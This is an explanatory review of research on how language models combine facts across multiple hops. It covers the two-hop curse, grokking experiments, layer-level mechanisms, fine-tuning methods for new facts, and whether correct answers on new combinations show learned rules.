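*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured single-pass accuracy in October 2026 on two kinds of question. In the first, the prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model must name a point a given number of hops from a starting point. Fifteen open models were tested with their reasoning switched off. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the largest, named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but their accuracy was only 9–40% for a point two hops away. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

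The second kind of question chains together real facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the year of birth of the director of *Jaws*. There were 200 chains of each length, from one to six hops. Detkov and colleagues presented the facts in three ways:

- In the prompt, with invented names, so that the model couldn't rely on memory. The prompt also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations.
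- Only in the weights. They left out any chain that contained a fact the model didn't know.
- In both places, with real names and 16 real decoy chains in the prompt.

They report these results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

| Where the facts were | Two hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100% | 4–29% |
| Weights | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| Both | not reported | 36–71% |

The models combined facts from the prompt far better than facts from their weights. With facts in the weights, accuracy was already 12% or lower at four hops. The models had answered every single-fact question correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain the low accuracy.

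With facts in the prompt, Kimi did best on long chains, and its scores can test the idea of a constant rate:

| Hops | Accuracy | Ratio to the previous length |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 99% | |
| Four | 81% | 0.82 |
| Five | 58% | 0.72 |
| Six | 29% | 0.50 |

A constant success rate per hop that gives 99% accuracy at three hops would give 98% at six. Instead, the ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.50, so each extra hop reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the one before. With 200 chains at each length, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

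The ratios aren't exact success rates for each hop, because each length used different chains. The kinds of fact probably differ too. A year of birth can only come at the end of a chain, so longer chains must rely more on relations that lead to another person, place or thing. Longer chains also came with more decoy facts. If every decoy chain was as long as the real one, the prompt contained 51 facts at three hops and 102 at six. A cleaner test would ask about the third, fourth, fifth and sixth links of the same chain, with the same number of decoy facts each time.

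One might expect accuracy to fall faster with each added hop if a transformer can complete only a few hops in a single pass. It has a fixed number of layers, and it must finish the first hop early enough for later layers to use the result in the second.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calculates how large a network that stores facts in its weights must be to answer questions with several hops. Without written steps, the network needs either a very wide layer or much longer embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. The required embedding length grows roughly as *R<sup>k</sup>*, where *R* is the number of kinds of relation and *k* the number of hops. With 16 relations, each extra hop makes the required embedding about 16 times as long. With written steps, a single layer is enough for any number of hops, and small trained networks that wrote out their steps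 answered questions of up to four hops almost perfectly. This construction doesn't show how large language models actually handle extra hops.

Experiments that trained models from scratch also suggest that combining facts in a single pass requires a lot of capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's years of birth. All the models scored 99–100% on one-hop questions. On two-hop questions, only the largest models, with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text, reached about 50%. Most of the others scored close to chance.

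### Is there a limit on what one answer can hold?

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound …* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of limited capacity. The paper uses "single pass" to mean one response, including any reasoning the model writes in it, so the term covers more than answers without written steps.

They compare two quantities, both measured in bits. The demand β is how uncertain the answer still is once the question and the text are known. The capacity *C* is the most information that the model's response can carry. Building on a theorem by the information theorist Robert Fano, they show that when all the possible answers are about equally likely,

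accuracy ≤ (*C* + 1)/β

whenever β is greater than *C* + 1. Below that point the limit is 100%. With a capacity of 200 bits and a demand of 400, for instance, accuracy can't exceed about 50%. Wan and colleagues call the sudden drop beyond the threshold an "accuracy cliff".

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't limit accuracy on questions like these. If the text contains all the necessary facts, it determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains and β is zero. The bound then allows perfect accuracy however many hops the question has.

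To make predictions, Wan and colleagues assume a different demand, β = β<sub>0</sub> + α*L*γ<sup>*h*−1</sup>, where *L* is the length of the text and *h* the number of hops. They fitted β<sub>0</sub>, α, γ and *C* to the observed scores separately for each way of prompting. The close match shows that accuracy falls in a regular way as questions and texts get longer, but not that the model ran out of capacity, because other explanations predict a similar fall.

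### Long texts and distracting facts

The experiment that Wan and colleagues ran is more informative than the theorem, because it varied the number of hops and the length of the text separately. They placed the necessary facts among similar but irrelevant ones and tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 300 questions for each combination. The scores are F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers:

| Hops | Direct answer, 500 tokens | Direct answer, 10,000 tokens | Written reasoning, 500 tokens | Written reasoning, 10,000 tokens |
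|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Four | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

In the short text, accuracy fell sharply with each hop when the model answered directly, but when it wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was almost as high for four hops as for one. The extra hops were therefore hard mainly because the model had to combine the facts without writing anything down, as in *ImplicitHop*.

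In the long text, writing out its reasoning no longer kept the model accurate as questions needed more facts. The model found a single fact almost perfectly among 10,000 tokens, but its score fell to 0.09 when it had to find and combine four. This large drop required both several facts and a long text, since either one alone lowered the score only slightly.

The model's score on four-hop questions in a 4,000-token text rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when Wan and colleagues had it answer one hop at a time in separate calls and discarded its reasoning after each call. The model still had to read the same text each time, so much of the difficulty came from doing all the steps in one response. With a 10,000-token text, the model scored only 0.30 using separate calls.

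The longer texts also contained more misleading facts, so the design doesn't show whether length or distraction reduced accuracy more. *Physics of Language Models* provides some evidence that length matters even without misleading facts. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing that its largest models had on two-hop questions.

A long question can also require a model to keep track of more things at once. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made easy tasks longer without making any step harder, for example by asking models to count certain words in longer and longer paragraphs. It tested leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and attributed their failures to four causes: small errors that add up, relevant details lost in a long text, a growing amount to keep track of, and educated guesses in place of the full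 calculation. Lengthening a task can trigger several of these at once, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### A few decisive steps

All of these accounts suggest that accuracy falls as chains get longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that length is often the wrong thing to count. They were responding to the claim that a model with a 1% error rate per token would produce a flawless 100-token text only 37% of the time, and almost never a flawless long one.

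They argue that most tokens are easy, because grammar and the preceding words nearly determine them. A small share, about 9% in one study they cite, depend on information much earlier in the text. If *k* of the *n* tokens are decisive, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

where *e*<sub>key</sub> is the error rate on decisive tokens and *e*<sub>non</sub> the much lower rate on the others. If the number of decisive tokens stops growing, accuracy stops falling almost entirely, however long the text gets. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they built this model from other people's findings and didn't fit it to data.

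Their argument explains why a long answer need not be less reliable than a short one, and it suggests that a few steps may account for most of the errors. But each new fact a question needs adds a decisive step, so the argument doesn't predict that accuracy will hold up as the number of facts grows.

Omanic's four-step questions show how errors at each step lower accuracy on the whole question. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning and was given the correct answers to earlier steps, it scored 94%, 96%, 93% and 80% on the four steps. Multiplying these gives 66%, and Gu and colleagues found that it answered 71% of the whole questions correctly. Accuracy on whole questions was also 0.4 to 7.5 points higher than the product for the other two models with reported step scores, and for all three models under direct prompting. Some of this difference is probably luck, since a model that gets a step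 wrong can still pick the right option out of four.

The product comes close because it uses a different rate for each step. If GPT-5.4 had been as reliable on the fourth step as on the first three, the product would have been 78% instead of 66%.

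## Why do models fail to combine facts they learned separately?

Small errors at each step can explain why accuracy falls over ten or fifty steps, but a model that answers in a single pass often fails to combine even two facts. Detkov and colleagues reported that large open models answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, although the models had learned every fact they needed. A model can fail completely when it has learned both facts through fine-tuning.

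### The two-hop curse

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues named this failure the two-hop curse. Their experiment used 693 chains of facts about invented people. In one, Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the fine-tuning data contained both separate facts and the two-hop question with its answer. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. Although the models had seen hundreds of worked examples of combining a spouse with a birthplace, they did no better than chance on two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

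One possible cause is that a transformer processes a question through its layers only once, from bottom to top. If the model stored Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than the one where it retrieves "Hay", it retrieves the name too late to look up the birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues pointed out that this can't be the whole explanation, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. They also tested the explanation on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the facts about spouses into the lowest layers only and the facts about birthplaces into the layers above. The model still performed close to chance.

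The model also beat chance when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, or when only the first fact was new. In the second case, Llama 3 learned through fine-tuning that an invented person's favourite programming language was, say, Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language, which it could have learned in its original training. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly in a single pass. When asked directly who created the languages, it was right about 65% of the time.

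### Which fact needs practice?

Other researchers avoid any doubt about what a pretrained model has read by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts made of symbols.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. The network learned every fact individually, and it also trained on two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. Those facts can be called practised, and the other 5%, which appeared in no two-hop training question, can be called isolated.

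After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly but at most 9% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After about fifty times as much training, it answered almost all of those too. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking. The network still showed no sign of success on questions that joined two isolated facts after 2 million steps.

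Wang and colleagues tested only pairs in which both facts were practised or both were isolated, so their result doesn't show which of the two facts caused the trouble. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the two mixed pairs. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same four-way test on an eight-layer network that they had trained for 3.5 million steps:

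| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% |

The network had learned each of these facts as a single question. The outcome depended on whether it had practised the second fact in combination.

Ye and colleagues found an even stricter limit when they removed some facts from the second position in every two-hop training question but left them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second position, while its other answers didn't suffer. For example, suppose that Ana's closest friend is Ben and Ben's closest friend is Carla. Training on "When was Ben's closest friend born?" uses the fact about Ben as the first step. This would not help the network answer "Who is the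 closest friend of Ana's closest friend?", which uses the same fact as the second step.

### Swapping the bridge entity

Each layer of the network produces a new list of numbers, called an internal state, for every word of the question. To see what goes wrong, researchers can copy an internal state from one run of the network into another and check whether the answer changes.

In the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, the internal state clearly represents the bridge entity by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rises in the layers above. The lower layers therefore seem to complete the first hop and the upper layers the second.

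In the question "When was Ana's closest friend born?", the bridge is Ben. The fact "Carla's boss is Ben" also leads to Ben. For the swap, the researchers run that fact through the network, copy the internal state at layer 5 and paste it into the original question in place of the state that came from Ana. If the network still gives Ben's year of birth, its internal state for Ben is much the same whichever fact led to him. Zhang and colleagues also took the state for the second relation from a different question, so that the original answer could not leak through. They pasted in random noise to check that the position mattered, and accuracy dropped.

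Early in training, the swap mostly failed. The network seemed to represent Ben differently in every fact that mentioned him. States copied from practised facts began to work around the time the network learned to answer new questions that combined two practised facts. States copied from isolated facts began to work later, and the network also learned later to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. The timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other, but it suggests a plausible reason why the network can combine an isolated first fact with a practised second one. Once it represents Ben the same way whichever fact led to him, it can use the second fact in either case.

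### Upper layers that only convert answers into words

The swap can't explain why models fail when the second fact is isolated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a difference between answering a single question and using the same fact inside a longer one. When the network answers "When was Ben born?", its lower layers find 1990, and its upper layers only have to convert it into the output word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Ben, so the upper layers have to look up his year of birth. Training on the single question didn't teach them to do that.

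Two tests support this account. In the first test, for single facts, a linear formula predicted the state in the last layer almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than convert that state into another form. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions. In the second test, the researchers blocked the flow of information inside the top three layers. Blocking information from the starting entity hardly changed single-fact answers, but blocking information from the bridge entity reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

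Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They argued that the upper layers store a second copy of a fact only if training uses it as a second step, because storing it there does not otherwise lower the training loss. Their results on a comparison task support this argument. When their network had to compare two entities, for example by age, it could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and it succeeded with isolated facts as well.

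### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, giving them access should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues first trained the upper layers directly on these facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact, even though the extra training contained no two-hop questions.

They then tried a simpler design, a looped network. Its bottom four and top four layers share weights, so each question passes through the same block twice. What the block learned from single questions is therefore also available for the second hop. This can only work if the internal state for Ben after the first pass resembles the one the block produces when it reads the word "Ben". They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when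 they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and roughly zero in the ordinary one.

The looped network did well on all four kinds of question, both with symbols and with real facts from Wikidata written in English:

| First fact | Second fact | Symbols | Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | 97% | 79% |
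| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 66% |

Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report lower figures for the symbols, 80% with an isolated first fact and 60% with two isolated facts. These figures probably come from a shallower network, because looped networks with more layers did better. A looped network built like Meta's Llama models scored only 54% on two isolated facts made of symbols.

The training data was also unusually favourable. The researchers picked a dense part of Wikidata so they could supply 7.2 two-hop training questions for every practised fact. In one widely used collection of real two-hop questions, the ratio is about 0.5, which is too low even for an ordinary network to learn to combine practised facts.

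Another repair changes only the training data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that the input "Ben" has the answer "Ben". In synthetic tests, adding these examples let transformers combine facts that they had previously failed to combine. Ordinary text often repeats names, so pretrained models may already get similar practice.

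These repairs may not work for facts a network learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested a transformer with shared weights that had already learned to combine facts, and reports that this ability may not extend to new facts as expected.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues tested whether practice had the same effect in ordinary English. Small models trained only on separate biographies of 100,000 invented people answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out group correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions. Models with six times as many weights did no better.

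The researchers then added training text that joined two facts about people in the first group. How the text was worded made a large difference:

| Added text about the first group | Two hops, first group | Two hops, held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the bridge out, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
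| The same facts without the bridge, in a database-like notation | 71% | 1% |
| All of these kinds of text together | 76% | 1% |

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if it met that person in combined contexts during its original training. But the first group's scores may not measure combining at all, because a sentence that leaves the bridge out states the answer to a two-hop question directly, and a model could recall it. The sentences in the third row add up to about 1,400 tokens per person, which seems to be enough to state all 16 two-hop facts about that person several times.

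Two further results fit this reading. The models scored 1% on three-hop questions, which no training sentence answered directly. When a model trained on the most successful mix knew both parts of a question, it answered the whole question correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 76% over all questions. A model that combined facts should do better on questions where it knows both. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught associations with particular people rather than a way to combine facts about anyone.

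The models failed on the held-out people, who never appeared in a combined context as the person in the question, as the bridge or as the answer. This happened with every mix of text, and a model built like Llama failed in the same way. Because the models had none of these three kinds of practice with the held-out people, the experiment can't show which kind mattered. The four-way tests suggest that it was practice with these people's facts in second position.

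### When a new fact is the answer, and when it is the bridge

In most of these experiments, the networks learned everything from scratch, or both facts were new. In practice, people more often fine-tune a model that already knows a great deal, adding or changing a few facts. Shi studied this case and found that a new fact can play two different roles.

Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model that a certain skater is now a citizen of Latvia. If the question is "Of which country is the winner of that competition a citizen?", the new fact supplies the answer. If the question is "What is the official language of the country she is a citizen of?", the new fact only supplies the bridge, and the answer is something the model has long known about Latvia. Shi's results for plain fine-tuning were:

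| Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new fact supplies the answer | 81–89% |
| The new fact supplies the bridge | about 30% |
| The same chains as in the row above, with the model's original facts | 51–54% |

In the test on the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya, the fine-tuned model completed the sentence about the official language with "Latvia". Fine-tuned models named the bridge like this, instead of the final answer, in 25–56% of their wrong answers. Three small pretrained models made the same error in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* In other cases the model kept using the old fact.

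The usual way of scoring hid this failure because it pooled two kinds of question in unequal numbers. In the standard test for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, the new fact supplied the answer in 241 of 300 questions. The model got 81% of those right and 30% of the other 59, which works out to the 71% pooled accuracy that Shi reports. An even mix of the two kinds would have given about 55%.

Pooling also changed which method looked better. CaKE, an earlier method that adds practice questions written by another model, beat plain fine-tuning by 75% to 71% on the pooled score. On the bridge questions alone, CaKE scored 27% and plain fine-tuning scored 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

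Even the 81–89% may overstate how well plain fine-tuning teaches models to combine facts. Each test taught the model only one or two changed facts, repeated many times, which can make it say the new word too readily. Of the questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly about the same relation for other people or things, it got only 42% right after fine-tuning. If it often answered "Latvia" to questions about citizenship, it would get many questions right without combining any facts.

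### Pasting in the right bridge

Shi used a replacement test to check whether the second step still works after fine-tuning. The test records an internal state from the model before fine-tuning, as it reads a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". It then pastes that state into the fine-tuned model as it processes the question, at the point where the model should have arrived at the bridge.

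Shi first ran the test on the original models to find the layers where the second step uses the bridge. Pasting in the right state helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, uses the bridge until about layer 24, so a state that arrives later has no effect.

After fine-tuning, pasting the new bridge into these layers raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the bridge questions from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5-7B, and to 35–51% in two other models. When Shi pasted in the old bridge or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%. The model could therefore still work out what follows from "Latvia", but it lacked an internal state that it could treat as Latvia.

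Comparing the states directly gave the same result. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the state at the bridge resembled the new entity more than the old one in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. In Shi's account, plain fine-tuning stores the new fact in a form the model can output as a word, but the next step needs a representation of the entity that it can read.

Balesni and colleagues had suggested something similar. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" only has to produce the word "Hay", but to combine this with a fact about Hay, it has to start another lookup from Hay. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem, because the written word "Hay" becomes part of the model's input.

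### Storing a fact in a form the model can use

Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the quantity that fine-tuning tries to minimise:

*L* = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + *w*(*L*<sub>read</sub> + *L*<sub>keep</sub>)

*L*<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary language-modelling error, which falls as the model gets better at producing the new fact in words. *L*<sub>read</sub> concerns the bridge:

*L*<sub>read</sub> = ‖*h*<sub>t</sub>(*d*) − *e*<sub>t</sub>(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*<sub>t</sub>(*o*)‖²

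Here *d* is a phrase that describes the bridge without naming it, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and *h*<sub>t</sub>(*d*) is the internal state at the end of that phrase in layer *t*. The target *e*<sub>t</sub>(*o*) is the original model's state in the same layer when it processes the name of the new entity, "Latvia". The term is zero when the two states are identical. Shi set *t* to the last layer in which the second step uses the bridge.

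*L*<sub>keep</sub> works in the same way for three other subjects of the same relation, but holds their states where they were so that the model doesn't learn that other people are Latvian too. The weight *w* was 3 in all the main tests. The training contains no two-hop questions.

The method more than doubled accuracy on bridge questions:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Model's original facts |
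|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 78% | 61% |

For the three smaller models, each score comes from 213 questions. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-7B is 65–77% with LEGIBLE and 48–61% with the original facts. The intervals for Llama overlap slightly, but both scores come from the same chains, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than the overlap suggests. Llama got 60 chains right with LEGIBLE but wrong with its original facts, and 35 right with its original facts but wrong with LEGIBLE.

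The scoring was lenient because a model had two attempts in different wordings and could also mention other names. Under a stricter rule that rejected any answer naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45–53%, the original facts 30–37% and plain fine-tuning 11–21%.

Shi also ran the benchmark on which Balesni and colleagues had found about 20% accuracy when the first fact was invented and the second was real. Llama's accuracy was 17% after plain fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE. The most it could have reached was 67%, given the second facts it knew. LEGIBLE did some damage to other knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B kept only 66% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

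The extra term's target matters more than having the term at all. Shi kept everything else fixed and trained the bridge towards other targets. Accuracy was only 22–23% when the target was the new word's output form, which makes the model produce that word, and 15–23% when the target was an unrelated entity.

A newly taught fact can work better than the model's original knowledge. Shi's explanation is that the original facts are often in the wrong form as well. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to reteach Qwen2.5-7B facts it already knew, which added no information. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on two-hop questions whose second steps this training hadn't touched. Plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

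### Why the explanations differ

Karmim and colleagues attribute this failure to missing exposure, Zhang and colleagues to upper layers that only convert answers into words, and Shi to facts stored in an unusable form. Each explanation has good evidence, but they apply to different settings.

A lack of exposure to facts in combination describes when ordinary transformers fail better than it explains why. The best evidence that exposure matters is an experiment in which Ye and colleagues removed facts from the second position and changed nothing else. Yet exposure isn't strictly necessary, as Karmim and colleagues propose, because looped networks combined isolated facts that they had never practised combining. It may still be necessary for an ordinary transformer trained in the usual way.

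The account based on upper layers explains that requirement well for networks trained from scratch, where the second fact causes the trouble. It can't explain the failures on Shi's bridge questions, because there the second fact comes from the model's original training and the model uses it as soon as it receives the right bridge.

In terms of the four-way test, Shi's bridge questions have an isolated first fact and a second fact that probably appeared in many combinations during the original training. The small networks got over 80% of such questions right, but only after very long training. Before that, internal states copied from isolated facts failed the swap test. This looks much like the mismatch Shi found after fine-tuning, so the two studies may show the same process at different stages.

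Fine-tuning may stop changing the model's weights too early to remove the mismatch. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, followed new facts through a model's layers during fine-tuning. Once the model could state a fact, its training error almost vanished, so further training hardly changed the weights. In the cases that failed, the fact had not yet spread to the layers where the model combines facts.

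One of Shi's results seems to contradict the upper-layer account. A pretrained model has never been trained to use a newly changed fact in second position, yet plain fine-tuning scored 81–89% on questions where the new fact came last. If some of that score comes from the model producing the new word too readily, a method that changes the model more precisely should score lower.

Shi's tests of such a method, AlphaEdit, bear this out. AlphaEdit writes a fact directly into the early layers that deal with the subject it names, and it left 93–99% of the model's answers about other subjects of the same relation intact. Its accuracy depended heavily on which fact had changed:

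| Changed fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second only | 9% | 6% | 12% |

As in the small networks, the model can use a new fact in the lower layers for the first step of a chain but not for the second. The upper-layer problem therefore doesn't seem to be limited to networks trained from scratch.

When both facts are new, a model may face both problems. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned six models of one to eight billion weights on pairs of biomedical or academic facts that the models hadn't known. The models could state 97–99.8% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the questions that chained two of them. The researchers then copied the models' internal state for the starting entity from one layer to another within the same question, which adds no information. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy rose to 18–54%,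 so much of the failure came from having the fact in the wrong place. Even then, the models failed on about half of the questions or more.

How well a remedy works also depends on the setting. Dai and colleagues added a training term that pulls a model's middle layers towards its later ones. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in Qwen2.5. When Shi tried the same method on bridge questions, where the second fact was old, it scored 11–25%, below plain fine-tuning.

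The finding that models handle the first hop in lower layers and the second in upper layers comes from two-hop questions, and it may not hold for longer chains in large models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, traced the layer at which each entity became readable in the internal states of two pretrained models. With four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, slightly before the first bridge entity. They didn't find this reversal in two-hop questions. They suggest that the model recalls several related facts at once in its early layers and later selects among them.

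A different network design may not be enough at larger scale either. Zhang and colleagues trained only small looped networks. *Physics of Language Models* tested several designs that mix attention with recurrent parts, which carry information forward from word to word, and none answered two-hop questions reliably. Shi's method works on large pretrained models, but Shi tested it on the version of the invented-people benchmark in which the model already knew the second fact. The method might not help with Russ, Hay and Showing, where the model would also need to find Hay's birthplace in its upper layers.

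## Do correct answers on new combinations show that a model has learned a rule?

A model that keeps failing on new combinations has probably not learned the rule behind them, but correct answers are much weaker evidence that it has. Training may have contained every piece of a question that is new as a whole, and a model that has stored those pieces may be able to answer it without any rule.

### Combinations that are new only in name

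In some tests, most of the held-out questions aren't new. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained networks to transform coloured grids, for example by rotating or recolouring them, and held out 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations. Capone then checked every held-out sequence against all the training data and found that only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples had an effect that didn't already appear there.

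The overlap arises because different sequences of operations can have the same effect. For example, giving a grid a half turn and then flipping it left to right is the same as flipping it top to bottom. A score on all 212 held-out pairs would therefore have measured performance almost entirely on familiar transformations. Capone tested the networks on the 100 new triples instead, and the best versions got about 19% of them exactly right.

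High scores on a better-known test have a similar explanation. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported human-like systematicity in a network that learns a tiny invented language from 14 worked examples. The made-up words stand for colours, or for operations that repeat or rearrange them. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues retrained this network, and it correctly answered 95.2% of 2,000 new questions about 200 new languages. But 178 of those languages used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training. Another 21 used new combinations of familiar types, and only one contained a new type.

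Willkomm and colleagues then tested the network on rules they wrote themselves. It scored 95% when a rule combined a familiar way of using an operation word with a familiar output pattern that training had never paired with it, against 96% for familiar pairings. It scored only 13–45% when a rule changed a property that had been the same throughout training, such as the position of the operation word, although the examples demonstrated the changed rules just as often.

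Lake and Baroni expected success only on problems like those in training, so the low scores alone are not surprising. Together with the high scores, they suggest that the network puts new words into familiar patterns instead of working out each rule from its examples. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) reports a similar limit in models that solve small rule-governed puzzles. A model's ability to use a new rule depended on whether the rule's components had occurred together in training, not on whether each had occurred alone.

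### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) looked for the memorised pieces behind a fine-tuned language model's correct answers. Its scores are out of date, because it tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT and GPT-4 correctly multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers only 55% and 59% of the time.

The researchers drew each problem as a graph of steps. Calculating 7 × 49 by hand means multiplying 7 by 9 to get 63, writing down 3 and carrying 6, multiplying 7 by 4 to get 28, and adding the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. In the graph, each digit and intermediate result is a point, and arrows lead to each result from the numbers used to calculate it. The depth of the graph is the number of steps in its longest chain. Its width roughly reflects the number of intermediate results to keep track of at once. Longer numbers make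 the graph deeper and wider.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which were four digits by two or three digits by three. It was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on problems with shallow or narrow computation graphs and tested it on problems with deeper or wider ones.

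When the training data spelled out every step, GPT-3 was again nearly perfect inside the trained range and failed entirely outside it. Some small networks improve late in training, but GPT-3 showed no gain on larger problems after 60 passes through the question-and-answer data, at a cost of $50,000.

The model's near-perfect score on unseen problems inside the trained range may not show that it had learned a rule. Dziri and colleagues counted how often each sub-calculation in a test problem had occurred in the training data. Sub-calculations had occurred significantly more often for the problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. The same was true of a second task, finding the largest sum of numbers in a list when no two of the chosen numbers may be neighbours.

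One would expect this of a model that matches pieces of problems to pieces it has stored. But the evidence is a correlation, and rare sub-calculations may also be harder. The researchers had no access to the model's internal states, so they couldn't observe any such matching directly.

Some final answers were correct even though the written steps contained errors. In one test, the fine-tuning data left out multiplications of four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. When the model answered these problems correctly, its steps still had at least one error 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model's original training data included many multiplications with their answers, but few with their intermediate steps.

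Parts of an answer can also be predictable without the full calculation. The last digit of 1,234 × 5,679 is 6 because 4 × 9 ends in 6, and the other digits don't matter. The researchers measured such shortcuts with relative information gain:

gain = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about one digit of the answer, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains after certain digits of the question are known. The gain is 1 for the last digit of the answer given the last digits of both numbers, because those digits determine it. The gain is also high for the first digit of the answer given the first digits of both numbers. The models learned these patterns and often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

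### When one fragment can stand in for another

Counting sub-calculations explains a model's successes after the test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to work out before the test which new questions a model could answer by matching fragments. The method is based on the idea that a learner may treat two fragments as interchangeable if both have led to the same answers in the same contexts.

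Suppose that the training data include two-hop questions with these answers:

| Fragment | When was … born? | What job does … have? | Where does … live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's closest friend | 1990 | nurse | not in training |
| Carla's boss | 1990 | nurse | Lisbon |
| Dan's teacher | 1990 | pilot | Rome |

"Ana's closest friend" and "Carla's boss" have the same answer in both contexts that they share. A learner can therefore substitute "Carla's boss" for "Ana's closest friend" and answer "Lisbon" when asked where Ana's closest friend lives. The answer to this new question is right because both fragments refer to Ben, but the learner never had to work out who Ana's closest friend is.

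Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent under two conditions:

- The training data contain at least *k* pairs of questions that differ only in this fragment.
- In every such pair, the two questions have the same answer.

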